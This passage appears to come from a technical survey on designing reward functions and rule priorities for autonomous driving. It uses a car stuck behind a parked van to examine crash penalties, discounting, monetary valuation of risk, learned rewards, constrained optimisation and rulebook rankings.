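Only the junction reward ranks the drives correctly. In the others, the points for movement far outweigh the crash penalty. The roundabout reward gives up to 5 points for speed every tenth of a second and subtracts 10 for a collision, so a collision cancels only the points a car can gain in a fifth of a second.

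The roundabout reward would also work badly behind the van. It subtracts 1 point for every second of the drive, and a collision ends the drive, so after ten seconds the car would have scored better by running into the van. Abouelazm and colleagues warn of this failure when a stationary obstacle blocks the way. Straying more than 2 metres from the planned route also ends the drive but loses only 1 point, so a car facing a van that won't move scores best by steering out of its lane at once. Oncoming traffic doesn't change the score unless the car hits it.

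Trial-and-error tuning probably explains why such rewards produced cars that drove acceptably. A team adjusts the weights until the car drives well with a particular simulator, learning algorithm and length of training. The same weights may give poor results when any of these changes, and a better algorithm may find ways to earn reward that a weaker one missed.

Some of the 19 papers deserve leniency. The racing car drove in a video game, and most of the others demonstrated learning methods that nobody planned to put on a road. Knox and colleagues say they don't mean to condemn the work. The survey is several years old, and the 2024 review covers some of the same papers. But that review found similar problems across a wider set, including crude sums and missing outcomes. It also found no established framework for validating a reward function apart from these eight checks.

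### The indifference point

The third check is to find the indifference point, the crash rate at which a car's reward function scores driving no better than staying parked.

Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre on a 10 km trip and loses $C$ points if it crashes, which it does halfway. Staying parked scores 0, arriving scores 10 and crashing scores 5 − C. If a share $p$ of trips succeed, driving ties with parking when

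$$10p + (1-p)(5 - C) = 0$$

This gives (C − 5)/10 successful trips for every crash. Each success covers 10 km and each crash another 5, so the distance per crash is

$$10 \times \frac{C-5}{10} + 5 = C \text{ kilometres}$$

Each kilometre earns 1 point and each crash subtracts $C$ points. If $C = 100$, the reward for driving therefore offsets one crash every 100 km, regardless of the trip's length.

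Two of the nine reward functions in the survey had an indifference point, a crash rate at which driving and parking score the same. That rate was one crash every 0.11 km for the junction reward and one every 1.02 km for the stricter reward, which was for driving through crowds. The other seven scored a guaranteed crash above parking.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far American drivers aged 16 and 17 travel between police-reported crashes, then multiplied the crash risk by 37 to represent drunk driving. A car that crashed 2,000 times as often as this drunk teenager would still have been acceptable under the strictest reward. These figures imply that the drunk teenager crashes about once every 2,000 km and a sober one about once every 75,000 km. The comparison is rough because police reports miss many minor collisions that a simulator would count, but correcting for that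 would not close a 2,000-fold gap.

A designer who gives 1 point per kilometre would need a crash penalty of about 75,000 to require even a sober teenager's crash rate. That sets a minimum standard for driving at all, but not how much risk the car may take to save time, because the example has no penalty for waiting. If the designer also deducts 0.1 points for each minute of delay, saving ten minutes is worth 1 point. To avoid a ten-minute wait behind the van, the car would then accept a 1% risk of a crash if the crash penalty were 100, but only a 1 in 75,000 risk if it were 75,000.

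### Low penalties in current research

Current research rewards often fail the same test. Cornelisse and colleagues give +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. If a crash ends the trip, a car that crashes on half its trips and completes the rest scores the same on average as a parked car. Each trip in their simulator lasts at most nine seconds, so this is about one crash every 14 seconds of driving.

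Their cars drove far better than that. A policy trained on this reward alone collided in 1.0% of test drives among copies of itself and 2.7% among recorded human traffic. In most simulated scenes, a car can arrive without hitting anything, and doing so earns the highest possible score however small the crash penalty is. The size of the crash penalty matters when a car must give something up for safety, which rarely happens in nine-second trips with no penalty for delay. Cornelisse and colleagues kept the reward simple so that they could measure the effect of adding human data.

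Another reason to start with a low penalty is that an untrained car crashes constantly, and if each crash carries a large penalty, it may learn that the best policy is never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest keeping the true penalty in the specification but using a lower one early in training, then raising it as the car improves. Starting from a policy that can already drive would also help. Either way, the low penalty should be temporary, and the finished policy should be evaluated with the true one.

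The effective penalty for a crash also depends on whether the car can keep driving afterwards. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), a car earns 1 point for arriving and loses 0.75 for each collision, but it can continue after a collision. A car that crashes once and still arrives therefore scores 0.25, which is better than the 0 it would score by staying parked. Driving and parking score the same when the car averages four crashes for every three completed trips. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a car that crashes, leaves the road or runs a red light stops where it is, so it also loses the chance to arrive.

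Sisask and colleagues give each simulated car its own random crash penalty, so that the traffic includes both careful and reckless drivers. Even the highest penalty is modest, though they describe some of these drivers as avoiding collisions at all costs. A car can earn 2 points by reaching all eight waypoints on a route, and it loses at most 2 for a crash at 10 m/s. Leaving aside the small rewards for each step, a car that crashes halfway ends on −1, so driving scores the same on average as staying parked when two trips in three end in such a crash. Penalties this small may be acceptable for populating a simulator, but the team eventually aims to drive a real car in Tartu, Estonia, and used the same maximum penalties when testing its policies.

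Scores used to compare finished systems need the check too. Distelzweig and colleagues give a drive zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise the score is a weighted sum for comfort, alignment with the lane and staying near its centre. This improves on a plain sum because a smooth ride can't make up for a crash. But a car that waits safely behind the van until time runs out also gets zero, so driving scores better than waiting if there is any chance of arriving.

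### Discounting distant crashes

Knox and colleagues left discounting out of their calculations because they regard it as an aid to learning, separate from the goal. But nearly all the papers they studied used it, and eight of the ten set the discount factor at 0.99 per step. If a step lasts 0.1 seconds, a crash 30 seconds (300 steps) ahead counts for 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, of its full penalty. A crash 6 seconds ahead, about the time it takes to pass the van, counts for 55%.

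The length of a step therefore matters as much as the discount factor. Among those eight papers, steps ranged from about 0.03 seconds to 2 seconds. With 2-second steps, a crash 30 seconds ahead keeps 86% of its penalty, while with 0.03-second steps it keeps about 0.01%. If a paper reports the discount factor but not the step length, readers can't tell how far ahead the car looks.

If the risk of a crash is constant, discounting shrinks rewards and penalties equally, so the indifference point does not change. Discounting causes problems when the reward arrives before the risk, and the 2018 reward with the opposite-lane penalty is a severe example. Every tenth of a second, the car receives a reward equal to its speed in km/h, and the discount factor is 0.9 per step.

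Suppose a car under that reward is 25 metres behind the van and travelling at 60 km/h. It can brake evenly to a stop in three seconds, or keep going and hit the van in one and a half. Both cover the same distance, so without discounting both earn about 900 points for speed, and the 100-point penalty for crashing makes braking the better choice. With the discount, the car that keeps going ends up with about 456 points even after the penalty, against about 428 for braking, because it earns its points sooner. If the van stays put, the reward therefore favours crashing into it over stopping, although the 2018 system also learned by imitation and may never have behaved this way.

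A designer who needs discounting for training to work can still compare the trained policies on their undiscounted returns. Stating the discount per second would also make mistakes like this easier to spot.

### Putting a price in money

The weights in a reward function are hard to choose partly because its terms have different units. For example, it is hard to say how much jerk is as bad as a broken headlight. Knox and colleagues propose measuring every term in money, so that the return becomes the expected gain or loss to everyone the drive affects. They knew of no earlier work that used such a measure as the objective for an automated car.

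Deaths are hard to price, but governments already put a dollar value on preventing them when they decide which safety measures are worth paying for. This value, called the value of a statistical life, is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $116 to reduce their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $11.6 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used $11.6 million for 2020, and designers should use its latest figure.

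To apply it at the van, assume that a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, that a collision with the oncoming car would kill someone one time in 50, and that it would otherwise cost $50,000 on average in injuries and repairs. These inputs are only illustrative. The expected cost of the collision is

$$\frac{\$11{,}600{,}000}{50} + \$50{,}000 = \$282{,}000$$

Five minutes of waiting costs $1.67, so pulling out is worthwhile only if the risk of a collision is below about 1 in 170,000. The tutorial reward discussed earlier made a risk of nearly 5% worthwhile to avoid a much shorter wait.

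At the same prices, if each kilometre of travel is worth $1 more than it costs, driving and staying parked are equally valuable when one such crash happens every 282,000 km. If the crash instead kills someone one time in 500, that distance falls to 73,000 km. Money makes the terms comparable, but the answer still depends heavily on estimates of crash severity, which are uncertain for a new kind of vehicle.

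Basing the value on willingness to pay also raises moral objections. Richer people can pay more for safety, so a method based strictly on willingness to pay would assign a lower value to deaths in poor neighbourhoods. A single national figure avoids this, but choosing it is a political decision as well as a measurement. There is also a problem of consent, because the figure reflects what people will pay to protect themselves, whereas at the van the passenger saves the time and the oncoming driver bears much of the risk.

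Some people also reject the idea that enough small conveniences can outweigh a death. At $20 an hour, $11.6 million equals 580,000 hours of passengers' time, so at these prices saving five minutes for each of seven million passengers would justify one death. Defenders can answer that societies already make such trades when they set speed limits, and that designers who refuse to name a price still set one through the weights. They are right about the weights, since every reward function in this section implied a price for a crash, whether or not its designers had worked it out. But neither point shows that a passenger's convenience should count against a stranger's life at the full market rate.

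Converting a reward into dollars is therefore most useful for checking the reward for mistakes. It would have exposed the flaw in the roundabout reward immediately, and it helps when comparing harms of the same kind, such as repairs and delays. It is a weaker basis for deciding what risks the car may impose on people who get nothing in return.

### Averages and worst cases

Expected return is an average, so a policy that maximises it treats a 1 in 100 chance of a $2,820 scrape as equal to a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $282,000 collision. Both cost $28.20 on average, but many people would regard the risk of the collision as worse.

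Tail-risk measures give extra weight to bad outcomes. The best known is conditional value at risk, the average cost in the worst share α of cases. If α is 1%, for example, it is the average cost over the worst 1% of cases.

Suppose pulling out round the van carries a one-in-a-million chance of the $282,000 collision and otherwise costs nothing, while waiting costs $1.67 for certain.

| Measure | Pull out | Wait | Better choice |
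|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all cases | $0.28 | $1.67 | Pull out |
| Average of the worst 20% | $1.41 | $1.67 | Pull out |
| Average of the worst 1% | $28.20 | $1.67 | Wait |

Conditional value at risk makes the car more cautious here by scaling up the crash penalty. When the probability of a crash is below α and nothing else is penalized, the measure equals the average penalty divided by α. Using the worst 1% of outcomes is then the same as multiplying the crash penalty by 100, which the designer could have done directly.

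The measure separates a rare disaster from a more frequent, smaller loss only when the tail is about as rare as the disaster. For the scrape and the serious collision, the worst 1% of cases still gives a tie at $2,820 each, while the worst 0.1% gives $2,820 for the scrape and $28,200 for the collision. Serious crashes are so rare in any one encounter that a useful tail would have to be tiny, which makes it hard to estimate. At one crash per million passes, a simulator needs about 100 million passes to produce 100 crashes, and it must also realistically reproduce the events that cause them.

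Designers also have to decide which outcomes the tail measure covers, because the worst 1% of one car's trips is a different set from the worst 1% of a fleet's years. The best plan at the start of a trip can stop being the best halfway through, because the worst 1% of the remaining outcomes has changed. If the measure counts crashes but not delay, never setting off will score best. Tail risk is a reasonable way to express extra dislike of catastrophe, but designers still have to set a penalty for a crash, as they do when they use the average.

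### Rewards learned from people

If people struggle to write down what they want, a computer might infer it from what they do or say. Several methods do this, and each handles the penalty for a crash differently.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain recorded driving, but many rewards fit the same record. Koev (2026), in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, notes that one of them is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every way of driving equally good. A common solution assumes that the probability of a driver choosing a course of action is proportional to the exponential of its return. If nine drivers in ten pull out at a certain gap and the rest wait, the inferred return for pulling out is ln 9, or about 2.2 points, higher than for waiting.

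That inference goes wrong when drivers differ. Suppose half of them would always pull out at 90 metres and half would always wait. The method then assigns both actions the same reward, as if every driver were indifferent, when none of them is. Koev describes how a reward learned from mixed drivers can reflect an arbitrary average or one group's style. A minority of dangerous drivers in the data can also raise the learned car's collision rate. His remedy adds a term that steers the result towards a style the designer has chosen, so the designer again has to decide what good driving is. It worked in small simulations with artificial drivers.

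A simpler method rewards the car for driving like people. *SPACeR* (2025) scores each action by the logarithm of its probability under a model of human driving. An action that people take half the time scores −0.7, and one they take 1% of the time scores −4.6. This discourages strange driving, including reckless actions, but it may also give a necessary swerve a low score if the model's training data contains few emergencies.

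Pairwise preferences avoid copying what drivers do. People watch two drives and say which is better, and a program fits returns to their answers. In the usual model, the probability that someone prefers drive A to drive B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G_A - G_B)}}$$

where $G$ is the return. Comparing drives is easier than scoring them, and the method can pick up qualities that nobody knows how to put in a formula. But it is poor at pricing crashes. Almost everyone prefers a safe stop to a collision, which shows the order and says little about the size of the difference.

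Mistaken answers may determine the penalty the model learns for a crash. If one answer in 1,000 wrongly favours the crash, the model puts the difference in reward between the two options at ln 999, or about 6.9 points. If 60% of people prefer a smooth ride to a jerky one, the difference is about 0.4 points. The model would then penalise a crash about as much as 17 jerky rides. To learn a realistic penalty, the designers would have to ask about risks, such as whether a five-minute wait is better than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision, and people are bad at judging such small probabilities.

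Datasets can also include scores that raters give to alternative paths through a scene. These scores show how much better one path is than another, but a scale with a fixed bottom limits how badly a crash can score. Suppose raters give 10 to an ideal drive, 8 to a sluggish one and 0 to a crash. A car that maximises the average score would risk a crash to get a 10 instead of a certain 8 whenever the chance of crashing was below 20%. Nobody should use the scores as a reward in this way, even though the raters may have judged every path sensibly. A designer can keep the scores for ranking safe paths and handle crashes separately.

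Inverse reward design treats the formula a designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind. Suppose someone penalised driving in the opposite lane heavily after testing only on roads without stopped vehicles. The penalty is good evidence that the car should stay on its own side of a clear road, but weak evidence about what it should do when its lane is blocked. The program therefore considers several possible goals and can act cautiously where those goals favour different actions. This helps in situations the designer forgot, but not if the designer misjudged how heavily to penalise a crash in the situations they did consider.

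Designers can also have AI models write the reward function. In *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect*, Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025) use several models that interpret images and text to write reward functions, examine how the car drives and revise the functions. This speeds up trial and error, but designers still have to judge the result. The researchers define a good reward as one that produces a high rate of completed tasks, and a completion rate counts a crash and a safe wait that runs out of time as equal failures.

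Learned rewards therefore need the same checks as handwritten ones. Knox and colleagues point out that there is no obvious way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the true goal. Their checks partly avoid this problem because they need only a few judgements that almost everyone shares. A developer can feed a learned reward three simulated drives, in which the car stays parked, crashes or arrives, and calculate the indifference point without understanding the network that produced the scores. Repeating the test in the van scenario, with different waits and crash speeds, would show how much crash risk the reward accepts to avoid a minute's delay.

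Three drives cannot reveal every loophole, and Abouelazm and colleagues argue that checking by hand is impractical for a task as complex as driving. They suggest building on existing programs that automatically generate dangerous traffic scenes. Such a program could search for scenes in which a crash earns a higher reward than a safe stop, and show each one to the designers before training begins.

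## Ranking duties that conflict

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one goal makes up for any loss on another. Suppose the reward function subtracts 10 points for crossing a solid line and 0.1 points for each second of waiting. The car then crosses the line whenever its predicted wait exceeds 100 seconds.

A designer who thinks not crossing the lane line matters more than convenience could rank the two strictly. The car would first compare its options by whether they cross the line and consider progress only to break ties, so it would wait indefinitely behind a van that never moves. Alternatively, the designer could keep the rule against crossing but let the car cross to pass a stationary vehicle when the way is clear.

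| Specification | Road clear, van leaves in 30 seconds | Road clear, van stays an hour | Oncoming car 90 metres away, van stays an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Wait | Cross | Cross, unless another term protects the oncoming driver |
| Strict order, line above progress | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| Explicit exception | Cross | Cross | Wait for the oncoming car, then cross |

The weighted sum of penalties for delay and for crossing the line makes the car wait 30 seconds beside an empty lane, but lets it pull out in front of someone when the delay is long. Both mistakes happen because every crossing carries the same penalty, whether or not it endangers anyone. Lowering that penalty stops the needless waiting but makes the car pull out in front of people more often.

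### Limits in place of prices

Constrained optimisation keeps the weighted sum for some goals and sets limits on others. The designer asks for the policy with the highest expected return among those that stay within the limits:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[G] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C_i] \le d_i$$

Here $C_i$ is the total of some cost over a drive, such as the number of collisions, and $d_i$ is the most the designer will accept on average. The usual way to solve this is to give each limit a multiplier $\lambda_i$ and train on

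$$\mathbb{E}[G] - \sum_i \lambda_i\,(\mathbb{E}[C_i] - d_i)$$

Training alternates between improving the policy under the current multipliers and updating the multipliers. Each update raises the multiplier for any limit the policy exceeds and lowers it, though never below zero, for any limit the policy stays under. The designer chooses an acceptable crash rate, and training finds the penalty that achieves it.

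People can debate a limit on the crash rate more easily than a penalty in points per crash. The limit's final multiplier also measures how much the average return would rise if the limit were loosened slightly. If the multiplier settles at 75,000 points per crash, allowing one more crash per million drives would raise the average return by about 0.075 points.

However, the limits apply to averages. If the designer allows one illegal crossing for every two blocked lanes, and all the blocked lanes look alike, the best policy may be to cross at random half the time. Limits can also contradict each other. If the car may never cross the line and must always arrive within an hour, no policy can satisfy both limits behind a van that stays all day. The multipliers then keep growing, and someone has to decide which limit to relax.

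### Strict order and the car that never moves

A strict ranking of rules is called a lexicographic order because it works like a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. To compare two drives, a program goes down the list from the most important rule until it finds one on which the drives differ. The drive that breaks that rule less is better, regardless of the rules below it.

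If each rule is either kept or broken, a weighted sum can enforce a strict ranking. The lowest rule gets a weight of 1, and each rule above it gets twice the weight of the one below. With four rules, breaking the top one adds a penalty of 8, while breaking the other three adds a total of 7. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) uses weights of this kind to score simulated drives in a benchmark with 19 rules. If those rules formed a single list, the top one would have a weight of 262,144.

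No weighted sum can reproduce a strict ranking when the top goal is continuous. A strict ranking with safety first puts any reduction in collision risk, however small, above any amount of progress. Under a weighted sum with a finite crash penalty, a small enough reduction is worth less than a second of delay. Suppose waiting behind a stopped van carries a crash risk of 2 in a billion, and passing it on an empty road carries a risk of 3 in a billion. Under the strict ranking, the car waits, and because the comparison is the same a minute later, it never moves.

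Learning makes the problem worse because a neural network's risk estimates contain errors, so two actions almost never tie exactly. The choice then depends on those errors, and the lower-ranked goals hardly ever affect it.

### Rulebooks

The best-known ranked specification for driving comes from nuTonomy, a self-driving car company owned by Aptiv. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) defines a rule as a function that gives every possible outcome a number, zero or higher, for how badly it violates the rule. An outcome includes the movements of everyone in the scene.

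One proposal is to write rules that remain useful after the car has broken them. A yes-or-no speed limit gives a car that has already exceeded the limit no reason to slow down. A better rule counts the seconds the car spends above the limit, or multiplies that time by the car's largest excess speed. For unavoidable collisions, the proposed rule would measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

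A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority, which may leave some pairs unranked. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if, for every rule on which $x$ does worse, there is a higher-priority rule on which $x$ does better:

$$r(x) > r(y)\ \Rightarrow\ \text{some } r' \text{ above } r \text{ has } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

When the rules form a single list, this reduces to lexicographic order. Censi and colleagues illustrate the general case with an obstacle in the car's lane, and three of their paths fit the van:

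| Path | Blocked | Too close to the van | Leaves the lane | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 1 | 1 | 0 | Shortest |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longer |
| Cross and pass | 0 | 0 | 1 | Longest |

The rulebook ranks the blockage rule highest and the length rule lowest. The clearance and lane-keeping rules fall between them and are not ranked against each other.

Squeezing past does worse than staying behind only on length. It does better on blockage, which outranks length, so it is the better path. Crossing does worse than squeezing past on lane keeping. The only rule above lane keeping is blockage, where the two paths tie, so crossing is not at least as good as squeezing past. Squeezing past fails the same test against crossing because it does worse on clearance, so the rulebook does not rank either path above the other.

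Censi and colleagues regard this as an advantage because a regulator can set the priorities it cares about and leave the rest to manufacturers. In planning tests for the company's research car, ranking clearance above lane keeping produced a path that crossed the lane boundary, while the opposite ranking produced one that stayed in the lane with less clearance. If the blockage rule ranks above both and nobody is coming the other way, the car passes the van under either ranking. On a real street, the rulebook would also need a collision rule above the blockage rule and a rule against making oncoming drivers brake.

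In these tests, the clearance rule stops affecting the choice of path once the car is far enough from the van. The violation is $\max(0, C_0 - \ell)$, where $\ell$ is the distance to the van and $C_0$ is the distance the designer considers enough. If $C_0$ is 1 metre, paths that pass at 1.2 metres and 3 metres tie, and the car uses the next rule in the ranking to choose between them. Without the threshold, a car that ranked clearance above lane keeping would swing out as far as it could, for gains too small to matter. The threshold is part of the rule's definition, so a reader who looked only at the ranking would miss it.

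A ranking can also encode a choice that many people would reject. In another of the planning tests, two vehicles suddenly appear 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and the car is going too fast to stop. When the rulebook treats all collisions alike, the car swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more room to brake and hits the vehicle there more slowly. When avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault ranks higher, it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle driving the wrong way, which makes for a harder crash. The idea of ranking blame above harm comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal model of fault. The example supports Censi and colleagues' argument that priorities about safety and liability should come from regulations developed after public debate.

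### Thresholds, tolerances and what they give up

The simplest way to fix a strict order is to add a threshold. If any crash risk below one in a million counts as zero, the car will pass the van. But the car then ignores differences in risk below the threshold, so it would choose a risk of 0.9 in a million over one of 0.1 in a million to save one second. It would still wait for hours to reduce a risk just above the threshold from 1.01 in a million to 0.99 in a million.

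A tolerance avoids the fixed cut-off by treating two risks as tied when they are close together. This can produce a circle. Suppose the tolerance is one in a million and the car has three options:

| Option | Crash risk per million | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a longer gap | 1.0 | 60 seconds |
| Pass slowly | 1.8 | 10 seconds |
| Pass quickly | 2.6 | 5 seconds |

Passing slowly ranks above waiting because their risks differ by no more than the tolerance and passing slowly causes less delay. Passing quickly ranks above passing slowly for the same reason. But waiting ranks above passing quickly, because their risks differ by more than the tolerance, so no option ranks above both of the others.

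A program can break the circle by discarding options that are too risky before comparing delays. It discards passing quickly and chooses to pass slowly. If waiting were not an option, however, it would choose to pass quickly. Its choice between the two ways of passing therefore depends on whether waiting is available, even though the car doesn't wait in either case.

Tolerances also add up. If each decision may add a one-in-a-million risk of a crash, and the car makes ten decisions a second, the risk could reach about 3.5% in an hour. The designer would need a risk budget for the whole drive, which brings back the limits of constrained optimisation.

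In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) rank the goals of a reinforcement-learning driving system. Safety, meaning no collisions and no leaving the road, comes first, followed by keeping clear of others, lane keeping, progress and comfort. They warn that strict priority can leave a car stationary because even a negligible gain in clearance outranks significant progress, so they build in a tolerance.

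For each action, the network estimates a separate distribution of returns for each goal, from the worst cases to the best, whereas most networks of this type estimate only one average return. For each goal, the program finds the best value that any action achieves at each point in the distribution and combines these values into an ideal. It then measures how far each action falls short of that ideal. If two actions' shortfalls differ by no more than a tolerance ε, they tie, and the program compares them on the next goal. It drops actions that lose on a higher-priority goal, and at least one action always remains.

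The researchers tested the method in CARLA at three junctions without traffic signals, none of which appeared in training. They trained each version three times. The baseline in the first row learned from a weighted sum of the same goals.

| Method | Collisions, half traffic | Collisions, full traffic | Successful drives, half traffic | Successful drives, full traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 24.8% | 53.8% | 73.7% | 43.4% |
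| Ranked, ε = 0.4 | 21.7% | 51.2% | 76.3% | 45.5% |
| Ranked, ε = 0.2 | 17.5% | 35.3% | 81.6% | 63.7% |
| Ranked when acting but not in training, ε = 0.2 | 13.6% | 33.5% | 81.6% | 61.2% |

Ranking clearly helped, and the tighter tolerance helped more. Yet in full traffic, a car that put safety above all else still crashed in about a third of its drives. Putting safety first can't prevent a crash if the network's estimates, which the ranking depends on, are wrong, or if the car has already driven into a position where every action is dangerous.

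Abouelazm and colleagues call the third version their best, and it has the highest success rate of the four in full traffic. The fourth looks slightly better by their own order of priorities because it collided less often at every traffic level, although the differences are within the variation between runs. In about 3% to 4% of its drives, the fourth version seems not to have crashed, left the road or succeeded. These stalled drives are better than crashes under a ranking that puts safety first, but both count as failures in a success rate.

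The tolerance is also hard to interpret. The method rescales the estimates for each goal before comparing them, so 0.2 doesn't correspond to any particular crash probability. A regulator who knew the setting still couldn't tell how much extra danger the car would ignore.

### Writing the exception down

An explicit exception needs a precise condition, and temporal logic is the usual language for one. It extends ordinary logic with operators about time, including **G** for "always" and **F** for "eventually". Using the earlier estimate that an oncoming driver at 30 mph must slow down if the gap is under 110 metres, the rule for the van could be

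$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{starts crossing} \rightarrow \text{van stationary} \wedge \text{gap} \ge 110\text{ m})$$

Whenever the car starts to cross, the van must be stationary and the gap must be at least 110 metres. The minimum applies only at the start because the two cars close the gap by about 110 metres during the pass, so requiring 110 metres throughout would mean starting with about 220.

Signal temporal logic adds numbers and deadlines to temporal logic, and measures the margin by which a drive satisfies or violates a formula. If the formula requires a gap of 110 metres and the car pulls out with a gap of 90, it misses the condition by 20 metres. The score for "always" is the score at the worst moment of the drive, and the score for "and" is the lower of the two parts' scores. Designers can use these scores to measure violations, but a formula that combines a distance and a speed compares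 metres with metres per second unless they rescale one of them.

Chang and colleagues wrote most of their 19 rules in this logic and adjusted the scores where the standard ones were uninformative. The standard score for leaving the road is the area of the car that is off it, which stops growing once the whole car is off. They added the squared distance from the road, so a car in a field scores worse than one on the verge.

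Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, trained a simulated car to use an exception like this one. They made 1,000 scenes, each with an 80-metre path and an object blocking the lane. The car normally receives the full penalty for leaving its lane, but as it approaches the object, a program cuts that penalty to a tenth and leaves the collision penalty unchanged.

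The better of the two learning algorithms could not master the scenes when it controlled steering and acceleration directly. It did much better when it chose among planned paths, and better still with the exception included, but no version succeeded every time. In most of the failures, the car returned to its lane too early.

The experiment shows that a car can learn when to break a rule, but the paper leaves several problems for using the idea on a road. The penalty for driving off the road also falls to a tenth, though the exception covers only solid lines. The ranking is implemented as weights in a sum, so a large enough reward for finishing could still outweigh the penalty for a collision. The simulator also signals when the exception applies, whereas a real car would have to distinguish a parked van from one waiting in a queue. The paper cites a driving-licence website instead of the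 regulations for the German law on crossing solid lines.

### Reasoning about obligations

Temporal logic distinguishes drives that follow a rule from drives that break it. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, can also express what a driver should do after breaking a rule. For example, crossing the center line is forbidden, but passing a stationary vehicle on a clear road is permitted, and this permission overrides the prohibition. A driver who has crossed must return as soon as it is safe, whether or not the crossing was allowed. This last duty matters if an oncoming car appears while the automated car is halfway past the stationary vehicle, because a ban on crossing doesn't specify what to do once the car is over the line.

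Engineers can connect a reasoner of this kind to a learned policy by having it penalise forbidden actions during training or block them while the car is driving, before the policy selects an action. Blocking avoids having to choose the size of a penalty, but a policy trained without the block may end up in situations it never learned to handle. When every action breaks some rule, the reasoner also needs a ranking to find the least bad action. Both methods depend on perception. If the system doesn't detect a cyclist approaching behind the oncoming car, the reasoner may permit the crossing.

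Dagda and colleagues, whose Highway Code checks appeared earlier, use ordinary logic and the penalty approach. Their reward gives each applicable rule 1 point if the car's action satisfies it and −1 if not, then averages the points and adds a small bonus. The rules aren't ranked, so failing to yield to a pedestrian lowers the reward as much as following another car too closely. A separate model identifies pedestrians, weather and other features of the scene from camera images. If it misses a pedestrian, the yielding rule isn't applied and the car isn't penalized for failing to yield.

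The checks still changed the car's behaviour considerably. When trained only by imitation, the model never slowed down when the yielding rule required it, but after reinforcement learning the best version always did in the test images. On icy roads, the share of its actions that passed the speed check rose from 43.6% to 100%.

The researchers then retrained the best version with one rule missing from the reward each time:

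| Rules in the reward | Failed to yield | Too fast | Followed too closely |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Without yielding | 6.1% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| Without speed | 5.4% | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| Without following distance | 4.4% | 0.1% | 8.0% |

Dagda and colleagues conclude that each rule mainly teaches the behaviour it describes. The last column supports this conclusion, but the first does not, because removing the speed rule increased failures to yield almost as much as removing the yielding rule did. This is odd, since the yielding rule should have counted for more with fewer rules in the average. Whatever the cause, a developer who deletes one rule from a reward like this has to retest the others.

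### Learning the order from people

Drivers and passengers might help decide which rule should come first. Chang and colleagues compared their ranking of 19 driving rules with an existing dataset of 92 traffic scenes, in which people had chosen between pairs of possible paths. They ranked the rules in groups because there were more than 10³⁵ possible orders. Safety-critical rules came first, followed by keeping to the road layout, extra safety measures such as clearance, behaving in ways other road users can easily interpret, and precautions.

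The ranking agreed with people's preferences on 80.9% of the pairs. A random forest, a standard machine-learning method, reached 82.3% after training on the data. The typical annotator agreed with the overall preference about 84% of the time, so neither method had much room to improve.

When the researchers fitted a separate order to each scene, agreement rose to 86.0%. They take this as evidence that people's priorities depend on context, which may be true, but the test is weak. With safety fixed at the top, the other four groups have 24 possible orders, and picking the best one for each scene would improve agreement even if the differences between scenes were noise. The paper doesn't report testing the fitted orders on separate data.

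In one scene, several pedestrians walked close to the car. The original ranking favoured swerving to give them more room, while most people wanted the car to hold its course. The fitted order resolved this mismatch by putting predictability above clearance. The researchers also suggest that people didn't blame the car for a gap the pedestrians had closed, which seems a better explanation. If so, the clearance rule should depend on who closed the gap, and changing the priorities could make the car less careful when it closes the gap itself.

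The comparison also leaves out progress and comfort because of dataset limitations, so it provides no evidence on whether people would rank the solid line above getting past the van. The default ranking puts progress near the bottom, which would leave the car waiting indefinitely. Moving progress above the road-layout rules, as Chang and colleagues suggest for ambulances, would let the car cross the line, but it would also let progress override every other rule in that group.

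### Whether a ranking is easier to audit

Ranked specifications are in some respects easier to inspect than a list of weights, as their supporters say. Anyone can read that collisions rank above lane markings and object to the order. For any two drives, a program can identify the rule that decided between them. Rulebooks are also easier to amend safely than weighted sums, in which changing one weight can reverse many earlier preferences. Censi and colleagues prove that ranking a previously unranked pair, merging rules of equal rank or adding a new rule at the very bottom never reverses an earlier strict preference.

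But the order of the rules is only part of the specification. Chang and colleagues reworded the rule about staying on the correct side of the road so that it applied to the centre of the car instead of the whole car. A car could then pass the van with two wheels over the line and still comply. Although the ranking stayed the same, 69 of its verdicts changed, and a different rule became decisive in 171 cases. Changing how the program decides which vehicles are ahead or to the side altered only 23 verdicts but changed the decisive rule 251 times, so an auditor who checked only the verdicts would have missed most of these changes.

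The number of rules is another difficulty. nuTonomy's working rulebook had about 15 rules, but Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in a dozen priority groups. Few people could predict how a list that long would apply to a new situation.

The trained car may also depart from its specification, as the ranked policy did when it crashed in a third of its drives despite having a good list of priorities. None of these studies compared how reliably reviewers correct the same hidden mistakes in ranked and weighted specifications, so the claim that rankings are easier to audit remains untested in its strongest form.

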